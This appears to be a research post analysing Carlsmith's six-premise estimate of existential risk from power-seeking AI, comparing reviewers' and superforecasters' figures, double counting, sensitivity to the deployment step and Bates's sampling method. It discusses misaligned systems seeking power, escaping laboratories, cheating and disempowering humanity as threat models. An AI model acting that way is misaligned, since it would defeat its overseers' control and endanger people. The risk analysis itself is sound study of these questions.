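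Kaufman still thinks the method is useful. Businesses often estimate how many people will complete each step between seeing a product and buying it, and he says this works much better than guessing the final sales rate. He also notes that Yudkowsky offered only two examples of failure, which is too few to show that the method usually does harm.

A company estimating sales can count how many people complete each step and correct its figures, whereas nobody has observed how often a trillion-dollar AI failure leads to permanent disempowerment. Kaufman's defence therefore supports breaking a problem into steps in general, but gives little reason to trust any particular estimate of AI risk.

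Carlsmith accepts that all three problems could affect his estimate, but says that using fewer steps, or guessing the result directly, can hide how many things have to happen. He thinks his six premises divide his uncertainty into pieces of about the right size, and says he would feel "a *lot* less worried" about the next half-century if he learned even one was false.

Psychological research supports his warning about direct guesses. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge two events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, which is impossible. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that 80% or more of people's judgements show this error for some events, though it is very rare for others. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted by Farnam Street, attributes a related bias to anchoring. People start from the probability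 of a single step and don't adjust far enough, so they tend to overestimate the chance that every step will happen.

The product of the six probabilities may therefore be too low, while a direct guess of the chance that all six events happen may be too high. If the two estimates differ, at least one is wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which one.

Carlsmith's three-premise version doesn't settle whether the deployment step is counted twice either. Its total is slightly lower than the longer version's, but he tried to make the two agree.

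### Estimators whose two answers disagree

Most of the reviewers who gave all six probabilities gave an overall figure that is simply their product, apart from rounding. Their overall figures therefore can't serve as a check on the method. Daniel Kokotajlo is the clear exception, and Ben Garfinkel later said what he would have expected his figures to imply. The table adds four superforecasters whose two answers differed:

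| Person | Product of the six answers | Overall figure given or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | "Closer to a couple percent" |
| Superforecaster, AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Superforecaster, AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Kokotajlo said his real view was more pessimistic than the product, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. To reach 65% without changing his 77% for Timelines, he would have to raise his other five figures from an average of about 89% to about 97%. This illustrates Yudkowsky's point, since raising the average by about eight points raises the product by 21.

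But the 21 points don't come only from the fallacy. Kokotajlo also argued for giving some weight to the views of people more pessimistic than himself, and his overall figure could include catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

Garfinkel was surprised that his answers implied a total probability of only 0.4%. He thought that having so many steps might have biased the result downwards, even if the argument does need many things to be true. Carlsmith was sympathetic to that possibility. Fairly modest changes would bring Garfinkel's total to 2%, with Alignment Difficulty rising from 15% to 30%, High-Impact Failures from 50% to 75%, and Disempowerment from 30% to 50%.

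But his surprise could also mean that the decomposition worked. He might have started with a vague sense that the risk was a few percent, then found as he went through the steps that he didn't believe several of them.

Good Judgment asked its 21 superforecasters whether the product of their answers differed significantly from the probability they would have given without the steps, and in which direction. Thirteen gave an overall figure that matches their product after rounding. Four gave a higher one, though one of them had answered each question twice using different definitions. One gave a lower figure. The other three didn't commit to one overall figure, including one who answered "20% or around 0%" after giving premise probabilities that multiply to about 0.0002%.

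The mismatches tend to be in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, and a few are very large. AI expert 9's overall figure is more than 35 times the product. A slight reluctance to give high probabilities doesn't easily explain a gap that large. That forecaster may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind, misunderstood a premise, or given one of the answers carelessly. The thirteen matches aren't very reassuring either, because anyone can produce a match by multiplying their own answers.

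### Routes to catastrophe outside the premises

Carlsmith asked Soares which routes to catastrophe fall outside the premises. Soares mostly pointed to unintentional deployment, such as an escape from a laboratory, and to surprising violations of one condition or another. Carlsmith suggested another route, in which alignment turns out to be easy but people "mess up anyway".

A programmer who commented on the published reviews explained why an AI might do harm before anyone decides to deploy it. Programmers run new software hundreds of times on their own computers before releasing it. This programmer's laptop was more powerful than the server the software would eventually run on, had few internal barriers, and held keys to several other machines. If an AI were dangerous enough, running it on such a laptop to test whether it was safe could already be a disaster. Careful laboratories would use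 better-protected machines, but one careless person might be enough to cause the harm.

Reluctance to deploy a system doesn't prevent it from escaping by accident. Estimators who lower their overall risk estimate because they expect companies to hold dangerous systems back should therefore apply the reduction only to the risk from deliberate deployment. Better security and monitoring would do more to prevent an escape.

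Adding the omitted routes can cause double counting in the opposite direction, because an escaped system can still count as deployed under Carlsmith's fourth premise. An escape is outside his argument only if another premise is false, for instance if misaligned systems that look attractive to deploy are no easier to build than aligned ones.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 3% chance of a catastrophe that begins with an escape, and that all six premises would be true in two-thirds of those cases. If the original 5.1% estimate already includes that two-thirds, the total should rise by only one percentage point, to 6.1%. Adding the whole 3% would give 8.1% and count two percentage points twice.

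*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes the reverse of Yudkowsky's complaint: if someone slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes to an outcome and adds them together, the total can be far too high. Ten unlikely accidents, each put at 1%, add almost 10% to the estimated risk even if most of them really have a chance of one in a thousand.

### The dangerous valley

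Partial progress on alignment can increase the danger by making people more willing to deploy a system that behaves well enough to use but is still misaligned. Progress on alignment is therefore not always a reason to lower every later estimate.

Carlsmith's discussion of usefulness explains how the valley could form, though he doesn't use that term. Developers who get a system to reliably follow instructions have a product that people want, but they may not have solved the problem of how it behaves in the rarer case where it has a good opportunity to seize power.

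He gives GPT-3 as an early example of poor alignment making a system less useful. The model seemed to contain a lot of basic medical knowledge, but users had trouble getting at it because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict text, not to help people. Training later models to follow instructions made them much more useful and removed one of the obstacles to deploying them. The training could do this without removing every unwanted objective.

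A simple calculation shows how the risk can rise before it falls. The numbers are again invented:

| Progress on alignment | Chance that people deploy the system | Chance of a serious failure if they do | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Partial | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Nearly complete | 95% | 2% | 1.9% |

Moving from very little progress to partial progress more than halves the chance that a deployed system fails, but the overall risk rises about sevenfold because people become much more willing to deploy the system. An estimator who overlooked this change would multiply the old 5% chance of deployment by the new 40% chance of failure and conclude that the risk had fallen to 2%.

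Partial progress could even raise the probability of Alignment Difficulty. A method that makes systems polite and competent without changing their deeper objectives makes it easier to build misaligned systems that people want to use, but doesn't help much with building aligned ones.

The valley may be shallower than this example implies. Carlsmith notes that training might remove a system's willingness to harm people directly, even if the system still seeks power in milder ways. Partial progress would then reduce the damage as well as make deployment more attractive. Weaker or partly aligned systems could also help researchers finish the work. Because companies already sell agents that often cheat, very poor alignment is a weaker barrier to deployment than the example's 5% suggests.

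Even so, the valley is a good reason not to treat deployment as independent of alignment research. A report that a new model behaves much better in tests should lower the estimate of how often it misbehaves and raise the estimate of how widely people will use it.

### How much double counting the figures show

None of the published estimates clearly contains double counting. Proving it would require knowing what an estimator thought about a shared cause, such as caution, both before and after assuming that Alignment Difficulty was true. The surveys didn't ask for this, and we can't infer it from the premise probabilities. In the worked example, someone could reach 55% for High-Impact Failures by forgetting to update, or by believing that even careless developers have only a modest chance of causing so much damage.

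The best evidence that Carlsmith updated is his remark that the second and third premises raise the probability of a high-impact failure "a lot". But he doesn't give the starting probability, and he still cites people's strong incentives to avoid major mistakes as one reason for his remaining 35% doubt. If the third premise is true, some of those incentives have already failed to make misaligned systems unattractive. He may or may not have discounted them enough.

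If general optimism about developers were the main influence on both premises, people who gave a low figure for one should usually have given a low figure for the other. A rough test is the rank correlation between the answers, which runs from −1 if the two orderings are exactly reversed to 1 if they are the same. It is only about 0.1 for the ten expert reviewers who answered both questions in the standard form, and about −0.3 for the twenty superforecasters with figures for both.

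These groups are too small to establish much, and the negative figure could easily be due to chance. Still, the answers don't seem to reflect a general attitude to caution that raised or lowered estimates for both premises together. The superforecasters' answers look more like those of people who accept one premise and mostly doubt the other. Such people could still fail to update properly, but that wouldn't produce matching high or low answers.

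Estimates that rely heavily on caution at several steps are more likely to be too low than too high. Each true premise makes it more probable that developers were careless, and people tend to update too little on events they only imagine. Carlsmith's total is also too low as an estimate of all catastrophes from power-seeking AI because it leaves out some routes to catastrophe, but that isn't double counting. Estimates that rely on competition at several steps could be too high, as could those that ignore how a frightening failure might change people's behaviour.

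Future surveys could test for double counting by asking forecasters to estimate the probability of High-Impact Failures twice, once assuming cautious developers and once assuming careless ones. They could then ask how likely each case is if Alignment Difficulty is true. If a forecaster's single estimate for High-Impact Failures was well below the average of the two, weighted by those likelihoods, the forecaster probably counted caution twice.

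## How much final estimates depend on the deployment step

The simplest way to see how much an estimate depends on one step is to change only that step. High-Impact Failures has to serve as a proxy for the deployment step here, although it also covers the damage that follows.

Carlsmith's other five probabilities multiply to 7.9%. His total is therefore 7.9% times whatever he gives High-Impact Failures:

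| High-Impact Failures | Who gave this figure | Carlsmith's total would be |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Anonymous 1 | 0.8% |
| 25% | Superforecasters' final median | 2.0% |
| 65% | Carlsmith | 5.1% |
| 95% | Wallace | 7.5% |
| 100% | Nobody on the expert panel | 7.9% |

Readers who think Carlsmith trusts companies too much can't raise his total far by changing the deployment premise alone. He already gives it 65%, so treating it as certain would only multiply the total by about 1.5. Readers who think he is too cynical can lower the total by any factor. For example, giving the premise a probability of 1% would reduce the total to 0.08%.

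Greater pessimism about Alignment Difficulty or Disempowerment could raise Carlsmith's total more. He gives each of them 40%, and setting either to 100% would raise his total to 12.8%. Doing the same for Timelines would raise it to 7.9%, for Incentives to 6.4%, and for Catastrophe to 5.4%.

In 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without saying which premises had changed. High-Impact Failures can't explain the rise by itself, because even raising its probability to 100% and adding the percentage point or two that he would add for scenarios outside the premises leaves the total just below 10%.

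That extra point or two also limits how far optimism about deployment can lower the overall risk estimate. If High-Impact Failures were impossible, the six-premise argument would add nothing to the estimate, but Carlsmith would presumably still see some danger from power-seeking systems that don't meet his definitions.

### Where the reviewers disagree most

Ten of the expert reviewers gave usable figures for at least the first five premises. Dividing the highest answer by the lowest shows how far apart they were on each one. The last column leaves out the single highest and lowest answers to each question.

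| Premise | Range of answers | Highest ÷ lowest | Without Thorstad | Without the two extreme answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 10–90% | 9 | 9 | 3.1 |
| Incentives | 20–90% | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 0.1–80% | 800 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| High-Impact Failures | 10–95% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| Disempowerment | 0.5–95% | 190 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Catastrophe (nine answers) | 50–98% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

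With everyone included, High-Impact Failures matters little compared with Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, but Thorstad's very low answers produce nearly all of the spread on those two. Without him, High-Impact Failures has the widest spread, slightly ahead of Timelines. That result depends just as heavily on Anonymous 1. With both excluded, the highest answer on High-Impact Failures is only 2.4 times the lowest.

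People can disagree widely on one premise and still reach similar totals, because their answers to other premises can offset the difference. The clearest example is David Wallace and Anonymous 1, who both end up at about 2% overall, although Wallace gives High-Impact Failures 95% and Anonymous 1 gives it 10%. Wallace thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070, while Anonymous 1 puts that chance at 90%. Those two differences almost cancel, and the smaller differences on the other premises roughly do too.

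If Anonymous 1 and Wallace swapped their answers on High-Impact Failures and kept the rest, Anonymous 1's estimate would rise from about 2% to about 22%, and Wallace's would fall to about 0.2%. The importance of deployment therefore varies a lot between estimators. Each ten-point change in High-Impact Failures moves Carlsmith's total by 0.8 points, the product of Kokotajlo's answers by 4.8, and the product of Wallace's by less than 0.2. Deployment has little effect on the estimate of someone who doubts that the dangerous systems will exist by 2070.

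We can also replace every reviewer's figure for one premise with Carlsmith's and see how much disagreement remains. Leaving out Thorstad, the products of the reviewers' answers run from 0.4% to 44%, a factor of about 108. If they all accepted Carlsmith's 65% for High-Impact Failures, the factor would fall to about 60. Agreement on any of three other premises would reduce it more, to 45 for Alignment Difficulty, 42 for Timelines and 34 for Disempowerment.

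These factors depend only on the highest and lowest totals, so a different panel could easily rank the premises in another order. But if the reviewers on this panel agreed on High-Impact Failures, their highest and lowest totals would still be very far apart.

### What separates Carlsmith from the superforecasters

The product of Carlsmith's figures, 5.1%, is about 25 times the product of the superforecasters' final medians.

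Subtraction is a poor way to divide this gap among the premises, because each premise's share depends on the order in which they are changed. Lowering High-Impact Failures from 65% to 25% takes 3.2 percentage points off Carlsmith's total if it is changed first, but only 0.3 points if it is changed last, after the other premises have been set to the superforecasters' figures.

Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition, and the order of an addition doesn't matter. The share for High-Impact Failures is:

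ln(0.65 / 0.25) / ln(24.6) = 0.956 / 3.203 ≈ 30%

The same calculation for the rest gives:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith ÷ superforecasters | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three together | 20.8% | 41.8% | 0.5 | −22% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 27% |

The first three premises have a negative share because the superforecasters' probability that all three are true is twice Carlsmith's. This cancels most of the effect of their lower figure for High-Impact Failures, so the two sides nearly agree on the chance of a trillion dollars of damage (13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters).

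The estimates differ widely after the deployment step. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith calculates that the superforecasters' medians imply about a 0.5% chance of full human disempowerment, while his own figures imply 5.4%. More than 90% of the net gap comes from the last two premises, which are about what happens after people have deployed misaligned systems that have already done enormous damage. The premise about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe accounts for about as much of the gap as High-Impact Failures does.

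The shares would have been different a few months earlier, when the superforecasters worked alone in 2022 and their medians multiplied to about 0.9%. High-Impact Failures accounted for 44% of that smaller gap, Disempowerment for 62% and Catastrophe for 12%, while the first three premises offset 18%. The superforecasters later became slightly more sceptical of High-Impact Failures, but its share fell because they became much more sceptical of the two premises after it.

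These shares account only for the gap between the two products. They can't explain why the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, about five times their product, when Good Judgment asked them directly about the overall risk.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Changing one premise at a time shows what would happen if an estimate were wrong in a particular way, but not how likely that error is. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), work on catastrophic AI risk typically leaves this uncertainty implicit, discussing it in words or exploring several scenarios.

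One alternative is to give each premise a range of probabilities. A computer picks a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a spread of final estimates instead of a single one.

When Carlsmith tried a rough version of this sampling, the totals varied somewhat less than his earlier range of 0.1% to 40%. This is expected, because independent draws are rarely all low or all high across the six premises. But he warned that the method misses some correlations. If he is too optimistic about one premise because he is too optimistic about people in general, several of his figures will be wrong in the same direction, and very high or very low totals will be more likely than in the sampling.

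*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* puts Carlsmith's premises into a fuller computer model that uses probability distributions. People who discussed the model recommended giving outside evidence, such as market interest rates, as much weight as the model's estimate. If the two are averaged, each premise has half as much influence on the result. Being certain of High-Impact Failures would then raise Carlsmith's estimate by about 1.4 percentage points instead of 2.8.

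According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the discussants also thought Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism, but they did not think the solution was to switch to a structure with the opposite bias.

Researchers can also use sampling to measure which input matters most, by fixing one input at a time and seeing how much the spread of totals changes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this kind of test to nine scenarios in which people use AI for cyberattacks. None of the four risk factors was enough on its own to explain the uncertainty about total risk, and all four contributed about equally. That finding doesn't carry over to the release of misaligned systems, because the model is about people misusing AI, but the method would suit Carlsmith's premises well.

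Sampling doesn't automatically lower an estimate. If the draws are independent, the ordinary average of all the totals equals the product of the average answers. If Carlsmith's other figures stay fixed and High-Impact Failures is drawn from the ten reviewers' answers, the total varies from 0.8% to 7.5% but averages 4.8%, close to his original 5.1%. Drawing from the 21 superforecasters' first answers instead gives an average of 2.5%, which is lower only because the superforecasters gave lower answers.

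### Bates's 1.6%

The best-known attempt to apply sampling to Carlsmith's argument seems to show a much larger effect. Bates, who also published *Dissolving AI Risk* under the name Froolow, reports that sampling lowers the estimate from 18.7% to 1.6%.

He borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations, even though plausible-looking calculations suggest there should be many. They argued that multiplying single best guesses hides the chance that one factor is extremely small, in which case an apparently empty universe isn't surprising.

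Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. His questions resembled Carlsmith's but asked people to assume that AGI would be invented, set no 2070 deadline, and added a step in which nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task. Multiplying the average answers gave an overall risk of 18.7%, compared with an average of 23.2% when he asked for the overall risk directly.

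He then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, he took the answer to each question from a randomly chosen respondent, so a single forecast could combine the opinions of six people. The risk was below 3% in about half of these forecasts and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

One very low answer is enough to produce a low final estimate. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and the result stays there even if the sixth and last answer is 100%.

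But much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the kind of average Bates used. He converted each forecast into odds and took the geometric mean, which multiplies the values together and then takes a root. This gives a lot of weight to forecasts very close to zero. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 forecasts was about 9.6%.

If each result represents a way the world might be, the ordinary average is a better estimate of the chance of catastrophe than the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 33%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 17%, which is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of the odds would give less than 7%.

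One extreme answer can move a geometric mean a long way. The superforecasters' first answers on High-Impact Failures have an ordinary average of 31% and a geometric mean of about 10%. Leaving out the one person who answered 0.001% raises the ordinary average only to 33%, but raises the geometric mean to 15%.

Bates accepts that people can reasonably argue about averages, but he cares more about the spread. He thinks funders should have one plan for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk world, and should spend more on finding out which one they are in. This advice doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure.

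The result depends on the spread being realistic, and the most serious problem is correlation between a forecaster's answers. If one forecaster gives 10% for all six premises and another gives 90%, their totals are one in a million and 53%. A forecast that takes three answers from each has a total of 0.07%, although neither forecaster holds that combination of views. If the real disagreement is about whether people are generally competent, mixing the answers creates many futures in which people are competent at some steps and incompetent at others.

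Bates says the method is "incredibly brittle" when the answers are correlated. When he later kept each respondent's six answers together, the ordinary average rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Correlation therefore made a large difference to the ordinary average, but the low-risk results remained.

The method also can't correct for the choice of respondents. Bates recruited people who were already interested in AI risk, and he describes his result as a summary of what they believe. If that community overestimates or underestimates the risk, the model's estimate will be too high or too low as well.

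Deployment has only a small influence on Bates's totals. The question closest to High-Impact Failures asked whether an AGI would meet inputs that gave it the power to do a lot of damage. The average answer was 85.1%, so raising it to 100% would increase the overall estimate only from 18.7% to 22%. The self-described experts gave almost the same answer, 85.9%, though their overall estimate was much higher, at 29.6%. Most of that difference came from the question of whether an AGI would disempower humanity, where they averaged 75.9% and the full group averaged 57%. Bates concludes that we would learn more about the level of risk by asking whether people could contain a misbehaving AI than by asking about any other step.

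That conclusion may understate the deployment problem, because his model assumes that only one AGI is ever invented. He acknowledges that containing one AGI might not mean containing the next. If many developers each have to decide whether to release a dangerous system, a model with a single AGI omits much of the risk from those decisions.

Some researchers doubt that better sampling is enough. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, comments on the four survival stories discussed earlier and warns about the limits of "linear" risk models. He argues that the relationships between the layers of protection make destruction more probable than it first appears, even for someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence on AI catastrophe and recommends additional tools that don't require a probability.

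An analyst could give the probability of High-Impact Failures as an interval, such as 10% to 95%, without claiming that any part of the range is more likely than another. Carlsmith's total would then fall between 0.8% and 7.5%, and a policymaker could check whether a decision would be the same at both ends.

### Separating deployment from damage

All these tests change High-Impact Failures as a whole. The effect of changing only the chance of deployment depends on how an estimator divides the premise between deployment and damage:

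| Chance of deployment behind Carlsmith's 65% | Chance of great damage if deployed | Total risk if deployment were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 81% | 6.4% |
| 70% | 93% | 7.3% |

Carlsmith's written reasons suggest that the top row is right. In that case, becoming certain that people will deploy misaligned systems would raise his estimate by only about 0.3 percentage points.

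Reducing the chance of deployment is easier to analyse, because the split doesn't matter. If a new law made deployment a third less likely and changed nothing else, Carlsmith's total would fall by a third, from 5.1% to 3.4%, in every row. But a law strong enough to stop releases would probably have other effects. It might improve the monitoring of systems already in use, or push careless developers to work in secret.

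The uncertainty about the split is even greater when comparing two estimates, because the published figures don't show whether views on deployment widen or narrow the gap between them. Carlsmith's 65% means that his chance of deployment is between 65% and 100%, while the superforecasters' median of 25% allows anything from 25% to 100%. At one extreme, disagreement about deployment could account for 43% of the gap between the two products. At the other, the superforecasters would consider deployment more likely than Carlsmith does, which would narrow the gap by 13%.

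To measure how much final estimates depend on the deployment step, a survey would have to ask each forecaster for the chance that someone deploys a practically PS-misaligned APS system, assuming the first three premises are true. It would need to define deployment, including whether internal use and escapes count. It would then ask separately for the chance of a trillion dollars of damage if such a system is deployed.

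The survey should also ask for the chance of existential catastrophe both with and without deployment. Under Carlsmith's premises, the risk without deployment is zero, but a forecaster who worries about escapes would put it above zero. Suppose a forecaster accepts the first three premises and estimates a 26% risk of catastrophe with deployment and 6% without it. Lowering the chance of deployment from 95% to 50% would then reduce the overall risk from 25% to 16%. If the risk without deployment were zero, the overall risk would fall to 13%.

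McCaslin and colleagues already asked for pairs of estimates like these about other events, so forecasters can answer questions in this form. Researchers would need to publish each person's answers together, because separate medians don't show how someone's beliefs about deployment relate to their beliefs about everything else.
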